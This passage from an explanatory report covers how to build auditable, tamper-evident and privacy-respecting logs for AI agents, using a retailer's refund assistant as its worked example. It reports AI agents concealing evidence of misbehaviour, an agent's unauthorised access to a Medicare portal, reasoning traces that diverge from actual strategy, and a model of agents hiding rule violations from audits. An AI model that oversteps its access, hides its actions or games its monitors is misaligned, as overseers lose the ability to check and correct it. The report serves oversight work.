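In most refund cases, the assistant acts without an employee delegating the task to it, so it needs its own identity and permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends linking each agent's identity to a named person who is accountable for its configuration and behaviour. It also recommends identifiers that distinguish between running copies of the same agent. If the retailer ran 20 copies of the assistant and one had loaded last year's policy, an auditor could separate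 that copy's cases from the rest.

The record should separately identify the employee who delegates a task and the supervisor who approves a payment, because their roles differ. The supervisor's approval must also come from her own login. If the assistant can fill in the approver field, an entry such as "approved by employee 117" does not prove that she approved the payment.

Permissions can change while a case is open. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its owner corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. They recommend checking again at every action that needs permission. The log must then record the limit that applied at the time of each action. Otherwise, an auditor who looks up today's limit could blame the agent for a payment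 that was within its authority when it was made.

### When several agents or firms take part

Suppose the refund assistant sends the photographs of the boots to a damage-assessment agent from another supplier, and that agent calls an image tool. If the log shows only that the damage-assessment agent used the tool, the auditor can't connect the tool's answer to the refund. Each request therefore has to carry the case number and an identifier for the request that caused it, so that she can trace the tool's answer back to the customer's message.

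Even purpose-built software may fail to record part of the chain of agents behind an action. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, which members of their own group built to check an agent's tool calls before they run. It records the arguments, output, time and decision for every call it intercepts, including blocked ones, but it identifies the immediate actor more reliably than the agents further up the chain.

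Even with a complete chain, an auditor can't always find the cause of an error. Reid and colleagues separate three problems: the record may have gaps, it may be complete but too complicated for investigators to find the decisive step, or there may be no decisive step. For example, the damage agent might report "possible wear", the assistant might shorten this to "wear", and a third agent might write that the policy doesn't cover wear. Each has done something fairly reasonable, but the customer is wrongly refused. Better logging helps with gaps and complicated records. For errors with no single cause, the retailer has to decide in advance who will answer for the outcome.

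Records are most likely to become disconnected when a case involves several firms. The retailer holds the assistant's log, the supplier holds the damage agent's log, and a payment company holds the record of the transfer. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared way to verify which firm is behind each agent, a log that all the firms can trust, and a signature from each firm on the records of its own agents. A signature commits a firm to its account of what happened but doesn't prove that the account is true.

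South's paper finds that current login standards work well when one organisation controls everything, but have significant gaps when agents cross into other organisations or pass tasks to other agents. Until that changes, the retailer has to rely on contracts, which can require each supplier to store the retailer's case number with every request, keep the records for as long as the retailer does, and hand them over within a fixed number of days.

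Nian and colleagues have tried to reconstruct the chain without logs. In their method, agents leave a hidden statistical signal in their choice of words, and an auditor with the key can estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, the reported rate was only about 22% to 24%. That might give an investigator a lead, but it would be poor grounds for blaming a supplier, and the method can't show whether anyone approved a payment.

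### The assistant's own account of its reasons

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and most will explain a decision if asked. Both kinds of text are worth keeping, but neither is independent evidence of what happened. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows. An explanation requested a month later is even weaker evidence, because it is newly generated, possibly by a different version of the model.

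The auditor can compare the assistant's statements with entries that other systems made.

| Statement by the assistant | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| "I checked the delivery date" | An order lookup, with the date it returned |
| "A supervisor approved the refund" | An approval from the supervisor's own login |
| "The sole split because of a manufacturing fault" | A person's examination of the photographs or the boots |
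| "I paid because clause 6 requires it" | Nothing in the log; the policy shows that clause 6 exists, but not that it caused the decision |

The entry "sole split at the seam" in the boots record needs the same care, because it proves that the assistant produced those words at 10:02:17 but not that the sole had split there.

Reid and colleagues still consider reasoning traces among the best tools for understanding the context of an agent's decision and spotting signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal. For some tasks, the model can't reach an answer without writing certain steps down. A trace might show that the assistant misread "heel" as "seam", so the retailer would know where to look for similar errors. Reid and colleagues warn against using the results of this monitoring to train the agents, because the agents could learn to produce reasoning that passes inspection. The retailer can keep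 the traces in a separate field labeled as the AI's account and exclude that field from its compliance checks.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, the Act's logging duties for high-risk systems would cover the retailer's recruitment tool, but probably not the refund assistant.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
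| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act defines the required logs mostly by their purpose, which is to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record. A recruitment tool could therefore log thousands of events about each applicant without recording who approved a rejection. A regulator might object that such a log doesn't serve its purpose, but the provider couldn't have learned from the article which field was missing.

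The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item serves the same purpose as the approver field in the refund record.

Six months is a minimum, but the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Six months would be too short for many disputes. The physician who challenged Cigna won seven months after his blood test. By then, a company keeping logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence. New York City's proposed rule on customer service would require three years.

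The words "under its control" also limit the duty. If a supplier hosts the recruitment tool and stores all its logs, the retailer may have nothing to keep. The supplier could delete the logs after six months, just as a rejected applicant begins a claim against the retailer. To defend its decisions, a deployer needs a contract that gives it copies of the logs.

### Two logging standards

Providers may get more detail from ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, with a supporting information model. Organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, has a summary of what appears to be the same standard. According to VDE, each system needs a defined logging strategy and should log events during normal operation, monitoring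 and human oversight. An annex offers a sample data structure.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* is the draft of the European standard, EN 18229-1. The standard will provide terms, concepts, requirements and guidance on logging for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that both drafts serve Article 12 and that neither was final. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage. ISO's catalogue then listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production steps remaining, so it may have been published since. The European draft is further behind; CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment on 28 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, only about six months before the high-risk duties begin.

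CEN-CENELEC's entry for the draft also marks it as not harmonised with the AI Act. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, but following the draft does not create this presumption. A retailer that wants to cite either standard in a contract should check its status and specify the edition. The retailer should still list its own fields, because a general standard won't include its specific rules, such as requiring approval for refunds over $200.

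### Who builds the record, and how to test it

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance on managing the risks of AI agents, with auditability among its ten principles. The guidance makes developers responsible for building logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logs should also record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers adapt the logging to their own operations, protect the logs and set up alerts. If several agents take part, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep the audit trail coherent.

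For the retailer, this means the supplier has to make the assistant record blocked payments, and the retailer has to tell it which approvals matter. If each assumes the other is doing both, the approver field can be missing even though nobody decided to leave it out.

The guidance also asks developers to let users see what an agent did on their behalf. The boots customer could see a short list showing that the assistant looked up her order, a supervisor approved the refund and the money went to her card. She might be the first to notice a wrong card number.

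The guidance is voluntary. Many experts and companies contributed to it, which is good evidence that they agree on what to log. But it doesn't measure how many deployments log this information or whether investigators reach better conclusions as a result.

Nian and colleagues offer a shorter tool for comparing products, which they call an Auditability Card. It asks a supplier six questions:

- Which actions does the system record?
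- Which phases of a case does the record cover?
- Which rules can software check from it?
- How much of the chain of responsibility does it preserve?
- What protects it from changes?
- What happens if logs are missing or become separated from the case?

According to the sample card for Aegis, the tool has no built-in way to recover missing logs and depends on outside evidence. Knowing this, a buyer can arrange a second copy of the logs.

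A supplier can fill in the card with what its product is supposed to do, so the retailer should also ask for a demonstration. The retailer could have the assistant process a made-up $260 refund, first refusing approval and later granting it, and then ask for the complete record. An employee who wasn't present should be able to tell from the record alone what the assistant tried, what stopped it, who approved the payment and when.

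## How can an auditor know that the record is complete and unaltered?

An auditor may find every field she needs in the record of the boots refund and still not know whether somebody edited an entry last week or whether the log omits a second payment. Cryptography can reveal edits to existing entries, but she has to compare the log with somebody else's records to find events that were never logged.

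### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against changes on a four-level scale. Each level has a weakness, which the last column describes in the retailer's case.

| Level | What the software does | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Stores entries in an ordinary database | Anyone with write access can change $260 to $190 without leaving a trace |
| 1: append-only | Accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | The auditor has to trust whoever runs the storage |
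| 2: hash-chained | Links each entry to the previous one through a calculated value | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every value |
| 3: signed | Adds digital signatures that outsiders can verify | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false log |

The software makes a digital signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm, without access to the retailer's systems, that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text.

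The scale ranks techniques, but it also matters who controls them. An append-only log at an outside firm may be harder to falsify than a signed log whose key is on the same server as the refund assistant. The retailer also can't protect a log retroactively. If it signs January's log in March, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since then, but not whether anyone changed it in February.

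### A hash chain of four refunds

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value that serves as its fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each value from the new entry and the previous value:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

Suppose *H* multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. Starting from 0, four refunds give this chain.

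| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 7 × 0 + 80 = 80 | 080 |
| 2 | $260 | 7 × 80 + 260 = 820 | 820 |
| 3 | $45 | 7 × 820 + 45 = 5,785 | 785 |
| 4 | $130 | 7 × 785 + 130 = 5,625 | 625 |

An employee who let the second refund through without approval might change the recorded amount to $190, below the $200 limit. When the auditor recalculates the value for entry 2, she gets 750 instead of 820. If the employee has also replaced 820 with 750, the value for entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 750 + 45 is 5,295, which gives 295 instead of 785.

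He could make the altered chain consistent by also replacing the last two values with 295 and 195. Unless somebody outside his control had kept a copy of the original last value, 625, the auditor could not detect the change. Such a copy is called a checkpoint.

This *H* is too simple for real use because a $1,260 refund would give the same value as a $260 one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same value. They also apply the function to the whole entry, including the approver and the time.

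### What a hash chain misses

If the employee deletes the fourth entry, the other three still form a valid chain. A checkpoint solves this too, especially if it includes the number of entries. But it protects only the entries that existed when the software sent it. At ten entries a case, the assistant's 9,000 monthly cases produce about 125 entries an hour, so with hourly checkpoints someone could tamper with roughly that many entries before the next checkpoint. A checkpoint is one short line, so the retailer could just as easily send one every minute.

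A chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was logged. If the assistant pays $260 but logs $60, the chain protects the false figure. If the assistant logs nothing for the payment, every value in the chain will still be correct.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an auditor who reads only the agent's own log can never confirm that the agent always followed a rule. For example, an assistant might pay 400 refunds over $200 in a month, all with approval, and log them all. Or it might pay the same 400 plus one without approval, and leave that one out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from it which one happened. Chaining and signing the 400 entries would not reveal the missing refund, and neither would storing a checkpoint of them elsewhere.

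It is easier to prove that the agent broke the rule. One payment without an approval is enough, if the log of approvals is complete and outside the agent's control. This proof depends on independent systems, such as a payment company's, accurately recording whatever passes through them. These systems sometimes fail, so an auditor may need to check them too.

Zhao also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The first result is expected, because hash chains detect later edits and these faults were there from the start. The second is more informative, but 28 planted faults are too few to show how well outside logs work in general.

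### Sequence numbers and reconciliation

If the log's entries are numbered consecutively, a jump from 411 to 413 shows that one is missing. But this check can't reveal an event that was never logged, because it never received a number, so it is better for another system to assign the numbers. The retailer's website can number each refund request when the customer sends it, and the manager can check that each of the month's 10,000 numbered requests has an outcome. This would reveal any request the assistant dropped without paying or writing to the customer.

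The payment company can likewise number the refunds it makes for the assistant. The refunds need their own series, because if the same series also covered payments to suppliers, a gap in the refund numbers could be a supplier payment rather than a missing refund.

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events, entry by entry. Zhao recommends doing this in both directions. Checking each payment on the payment company's statement against the log shows whether the log is complete, and checking each logged payment against the statement shows whether it happened. If the statement lists 6,214 refunds for the month and the assistant's log lists 6,209, at least five refunds on the statement are missing from the log.

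| Result of the comparison | Refunds | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| In both, with the same amount | 6,202 | Nothing further |
| In both, with different amounts | 3 | Whether the log or the payment is wrong |
| Only in the payment company's statement | 9 | Who made the payment, and why the log has no entry |
| Only in the log | 4 | Whether the payment failed, is still on its way or never existed |

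The totals differ by only five, but 16 refunds need an explanation. A manager who compared only the totals might have attributed the difference to timing.

A missing log entry doesn't prove that an agent hid something. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company's mail gateway shows that four emails left an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would record the verdict on the fourth email as undecidable and name the record that would have settled it, such as one identifying the program that sent the email.

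Each kind of action needs a second record from a system that every such action must pass through. A refusal produces no payment, so the retailer has to compare refusals with the mail system's list of sent emails. If the assistant can issue gift vouchers, they may not appear in the payment company's records or the mail system's, in which case the retailer needs a record from another system.

### Who should keep the log?

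METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reports that AI agents have begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. The retailer should therefore assume that its assistant could alter any record within its reach. The people who run the assistant may also have mistakes to hide, so the log needs a custodian independent of both, such as the internal audit team or an outside firm.

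| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Request payments and submit its account of a case | Change or delete entries, or use the signing key |
| Payment gateway | Pass on payments, and add and sign an entry for each | Change or delete entries |
| Team that runs the assistant | Read the log | Change, delete or sign entries |
| Custodian | Store the log and decide who can read it | Issue refunds or change the assistant |
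| External auditor | Read the log and hold the checkpoints | Change anything |

The gateway writes the payment entry, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the assistant's account of what it paid. The custodian could still delete entries, but the auditor's checkpoints would expose this. A small retailer already has part of this arrangement, because its payment company keeps records for its own purposes.

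Adding a second AI system doesn't by itself make an audit independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares three ways of auditing an imaginary purchasing agent. The audit gets the lowest grade when the agent reports on its own controls. It gets the same grade when an internal audit team checks the agent with a second one, because both agents use the same family of models and the same connections. The highest-graded audit uses an outside firm, another vendor's model, ordinary rule-based software, and a log of signed tool calls with an outside witness. These grades come from analysis, not from a test of how many faults each arrangement catches.

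### The delay from logging, and recovery without logs

Protected logging need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their checker for tool calls, which also signs and chains its records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, the assistant's four tool calls in the boots case would take about 33 milliseconds longer.

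That figure covers reading the call, sending it to the checker and applying the policies, with no separate measurement for signing or storage. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set, but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At four calls a case, the refund assistant makes 36,000 calls a month, so the same rate would produce 432 false alarms a month. These would bother staff and customers far more than the delay. Nobody outside the group has replicated these results, and the retailer's rate could be different.

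The group also tested how much an investigator can learn from the hidden signal in agents' wording, described earlier, when the logs are missing. They arranged the agents in a chain, around a central agent, or in a tree. The recovered passages overlapped with the true ones by 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The method also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95.

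The method did much worse when the researchers removed all the agents' identities, though it still did better than the alternatives, which attributed no more than about 4% of the text correctly. It can't restore an altered entry, and the retailer has to install it beforehand because the signal must be in the text when the agents write it. If a damaged log doesn't show which agent turned "possible wear" into "wear", the method might identify the agent, but a second copy of the log would do so more reliably.

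### Why more audits can lead to more concealment

The durability of evidence also affects how well random checks deter violations. In an October 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model an agent that can break a rule and spend effort hiding the violation. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, their main result is that more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators more reason to hide what they did.

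A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the agent loses 100 points if it is caught. It can give up 8 points to hide a violation, which reduces the chance that the evidence survives from 100% to 20%.

| | Audit 5% of cases | Audit 20% of cases | Audit 20%, and evidence always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of violating openly | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of violating and hiding it | 9 | 12 | 28 |
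| Cheaper choice for a violator | Violate openly | Hide it | Violate openly |
| Gain needed to make a violation worthwhile | More than 5 | More than 12 | More than 20 |
| Share of violations that the auditor detects | 5% | 4% | 20% |

If the agent can destroy evidence, quadrupling the number of audits deters more violations, but the auditor detects a smaller share of those that remain. She could mistake the low detection rate for good behaviour. If the agent can't destroy evidence, the same number of audits deters even more violations, and the auditor detects 20% of the rest.

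In Gans and Holden's model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't know in advance which cases the auditor will check, and the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective. The model also supports giving an agent credit for reporting that it can't complete a task safely. Without that credit, an agent that would otherwise fail has little reason to follow the rules if the most it can lose is the reward for finishing.

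This is theory, and no experiment has shown that deployed agents respond to audits in this way. It also barely applies to ordinary errors, such as misreading a photograph, because the assistant has nothing to conceal. The retailer can still easily meet the first two conditions by keeping the log inaccessible to the assistant and choosing the sample after the assistant has closed the cases.

### A record that nobody had read

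In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The access occurred between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, though most accounts date it to 18 June. The dates below are in Australian time and come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

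| Date | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI's records let it report by email that its agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. But OpenAI found the incident only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. It began that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It then took another four weeks to tell the agency.

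The agency's own checks also failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Better logging would fix the problem if the portal's logs contained no sign of the access, but not if they did and nobody acted on it.

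Nian and colleagues define "audit detection latency" as the time from a violation until someone could establish it from the record. OpenAI may have done well by that measure, because its records may have been sufficient within hours. The measure doesn't include the weeks when nobody looked at them. A retailer should therefore measure the time until a person examines the evidence and, separately, the time until the people affected hear about the violation.

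Reading a backlog is also expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents using AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review covers agent tests back to November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours.

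The retailer has far less to read. Each night, software can verify the chain, compare the day's payments and emails with the log, and check the approval rule. It can send anything that doesn't match to a named person, set a deadline, and record when that person opens it. Zhao proposes testing auditors by planting known violations and then deleting some of the records. The retailer could run a simple version of this test by making a small payment outside the log and counting the days until somebody asks about it.

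### What outside assessors need

An outside assessor usually sees the records that the company chooses to provide. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for much wider access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. AI companies would log serious incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data. They would ask which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and how its reasoning changed during the incident. They would need full transcripts of the agent's work to answer the last question.

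On 6 October METR added that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of access lets an assessor judge whether the monitoring would detect a problem, as well as what it has already recorded.

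An auditor who receives full transcripts still needs proof that nothing was removed or changed. A LessWrong post, *the agents used better integrity primitives than their …*, objects that METR's and Redwood's reports on an agent incident could not prove that the transcripts were complete or unaltered. The transcripts may still be accurate, but nobody can add the missing proof now. If an outsider had received regular checkpoints while the agents were running, the investigators could at least have tested whether anyone had changed the entries afterwards. A retailer that expects an outside audit next year should therefore start sending checkpoints to the auditor now.

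## How can a deployment be inspected without exposing customers and staff?

The transcripts an auditor wants to see also contain personal data. The record of the boots refund contains the customer's message, two photographs from her home, her order, part of her card number and an email to her. It also shows, to the second, when employee 117 approved the payment. The refund assistant adds 9,000 of these records a month, and a thief, a curious employee or an opposing lawyer could learn as much from them as an auditor. Most checks need only a few of the fields, so the retailer can reduce this risk and keep the audit.

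### What the GDPR says about logs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers any log with information about identifiable people. Three principles in Article 5 limit such a log.

- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. An auditor who checks the $200 approval rule needs the amounts, the approver and the times, but not the photographs.
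- Purpose limitation: an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and not use them later in an incompatible way. The retailer can't collect photographs to decide refunds and then put them in an advertisement.
- Storage limitation: an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

These principles allow audit logs. A legal duty to keep a record is a valid reason to keep it, and a customer's right to have her data erased has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. But the exceptions cover only what the duty or claim requires. If the boots customer asks for erasure, the retailer can probably justify keeping the payment and the approval, but would struggle to justify keeping a photograph of her hallway. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but this probably doesn't apply to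 the refund assistant, so the retailer can't safely rely on it.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) warns that organisations are often tempted to record everything first and cut back later. The GDPR requires most organisations to keep a general description of how they process personal data, but it does not require them to keep records of every case forever. Yet one person surveyed for the paper believed that the GDPR and other regulations "require endless retention of business activity records".

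The GDPR also gives customers a right to a copy of their data. Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a customer in the EU without a screenshot could ask the company for its record of the conversation, if it had kept one.

### Separating events from conversations

The retailer can split each record in two. An event store holds the times, amounts, decisions, approvals and version numbers. A content store holds the messages, photographs and emails. The case number links the two stores, and each has its own access rules and deletion date. An auditor can then check whether all 400 large refunds in a month followed the approval rule, without reading any messages. However, once the retailer deletes the content, nobody can check whether the sole of the boot had split.

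The retailer can pseudonymise the event store by replacing each customer's name with a code, such as C-5530, and keeping the list that matches codes to names somewhere else. The manager can still count repeat contacts, because the same customer always has the same code. If the retailer destroys the list, it can no longer find the forty coat customers it owes money to.

A code doesn't make the data anonymous, because somebody who knows that a neighbour returned $260 boots on 14 April could find her case without the list. Under the GDPR, coded data remain personal data for the retailer, which can match them to names. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that the same data might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An outside auditor who receives only the event store might be in that position, depending on what else she can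 look up.

### Keeping a hash after deleting the text

Deleting a customer's message breaks the hash chain that protects the log if the software calculates the chain's values from the full text of messages. An auditor then can't tell a lawful deletion from tampering.

The log entry should contain only a hash of the message, and the message itself should stay in the content store. Because the software builds the chain from the entries, which never change, the retailer can delete the message a year later and the chain will still be valid. If the customer then produces her own copy, the auditor can hash it and see whether it matches. But the auditor can't recover a lost message from its hash, and the comparison will fail if even one comma in the copy has changed.

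Hashing does not anonymise a short or guessable value, because someone can hash every possibility and compare the results with the stored value. The last four digits of a card have only 10,000 possibilities, so a curious employee can recover 4471 from its hash almost instantly. A ten-digit telephone number has 10 billion, which a computer testing a billion a second would get through in ten seconds. Longer texts can be guessable too. If approval emails differ only in the name and amount, someone with a customer list can try each combination.

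The usual defence is a salt, a long random value that the software adds to the text before hashing it. The retailer has to keep the salt in the content store, so that it deletes the salt with the message. If the salt stays in the log beside the hash, the employee can add it to each of his 10,000 guesses. But once the salt is deleted, the auditor can't test the customer's copy either, unless the retailer included the salt in the email. The retailer therefore has to choose between being able to verify old messages and making guessing impossible.

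### Redaction, access logs and aggregate reports

Redaction removes sensitive details from a text before the software stores it. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that scans the data going in and out of an AI agent for sensitive items, such as US social security numbers, and can block them. The paper found that many agents, including some based on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to send such numbers to outside tools. The retailer therefore needs to scan messages both before they are stored and before the assistant passes them to another supplier.

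Redaction software finds numbers with a fixed format more easily than personal details in a sentence like "send it to my sister, she's at the clinic until Friday". Redaction can also remove something an auditor needs. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force that deleted the images of people its face recognition system had not matched, which protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

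Some people must still see the full text. The retailer can limit access by role, require a reason each time someone opens a case, and record who looked. Each month, the log's custodian can search for employees who opened cases they weren't handling. These controls discourage snooping but usually detect it only afterwards. The access log also adds to the records kept of what staff do.

Aggregate reports let managers see patterns without opening individual cases. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, does this for conversations with its Claude models. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations and checks for descriptions that could still identify someone. Anthropic has used Clio to look for coordinated misuse and to study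 what people use Claude for, including in its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025.

The minimum group size protects individuals but hides rare problems. If the retailer's reports left out groups of fewer than ten cases, its manager would see the forty coat refusals but not the nine monthly payments to strangers. An aggregate report also can't show whether a particular refund was right. The conversations still need protection, because the software has to read them to write the report.

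### Who may see the boots refund, and for how long?

The table applies these techniques to case R-48213. The periods are examples, not legal limits, and they run from the day the case closes.

| Field | Who may see it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and contact details | Staff handling the case | 1 year, then only the code |
| Message and photographs | Staff handling the case, case reviewers, and auditors who give a reason | 1 year, then a salted hash |
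| Email to the customer | The same people, and the customer | 1 year, then a salted hash |
| Card ending 4471 | Payments staff and auditors | 1 year, then "same card as purchase: yes" |
| Amount, times, decision, and policy and model versions | Managers and auditors | 3 years |
| Approver, employee 117 | Auditors and investigators; managers see "a supervisor" | 3 years |
| The assistant's written reasoning | Engineers and case reviewers | 90 days |
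| Log of who opened the case | The log's custodian and auditors | 1 year |

After three years, the retailer would hold events for 324,000 of the assistant's cases but the content of only 108,000, so a thief who copied everything would get a third as many conversations as if all the content had been kept. Later disputes would be harder to check. In the second year after the $260 refund, an auditor can confirm that a supervisor approved it before the payment, but she has to trust the software about whether the money went to the right card. New York City's proposed rule could require the retailer to keep more of the conversation for three years.

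If a customer disputes a refund, the retailer should keep the records of that case until the dispute ends. It should be able to pause deletion for individual cases.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a third party affected by an agent's action may need to see only the action, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. For example, if the customer's brother paid for the boots, he could see that $260 was refunded to his card and whom to contact, without reading the customer's messages.

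Software can also check the rules in a table like this. Zheng and colleagues turn privacy policies into a similar form, listing when an organisation collects each type of data, why it uses the data, who receives them and how long it keeps them. The retailer could search each night for photographs over a year old, or for managers who have seen an employee's number.

### The preserved ChatGPT conversations

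Logs can also be used for purposes that neither the company nor its users intended. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other publishers joined later. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs because the answers might reproduce or replace their journalism. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it.

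| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete |
| 26 June 2025 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds the order |
| 9 October 2025 | Wang ends the general duty to preserve new logs, with effect from 26 September |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed |
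| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds that order |
| 9 July 2026 | The publishers ask for sanctions against OpenAI |
| 14 August 2026 | OpenAI opposes the request |

For more than four months, OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had tried to delete, even those about health or marriage that had nothing to do with newspapers. The order did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts already barred OpenAI from storing their data. When the general duty ended, OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already preserved and keep preserving those of certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

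The 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules reduce the risk to users, but people may still be recognisable because they describe their own lives in these conversations.

The publishers have since accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). The requested sanctions could prevent OpenAI from relying on the 20-million-conversation sample. OpenAI denies violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright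 MDL*).

No ruling on sanctions appears to have been reported by the autumn. The publishers also asked the judge to decide parts of the case in their favour without a trial, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*. On 2 November, they were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

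A retailer is unlikely to face a case of this size, but an American court could order it to preserve its refund chats in a dispute over misleading answers. Having a written deletion schedule already in place would help it show that it hadn't deleted anything to avoid the lawsuit. If it stored different kinds of conversations separately, it could propose preserving only the relevant ones. It should not promise customers that their chats will always be deleted on schedule, since a court can suspend deletion.

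### Workers behind a curtain

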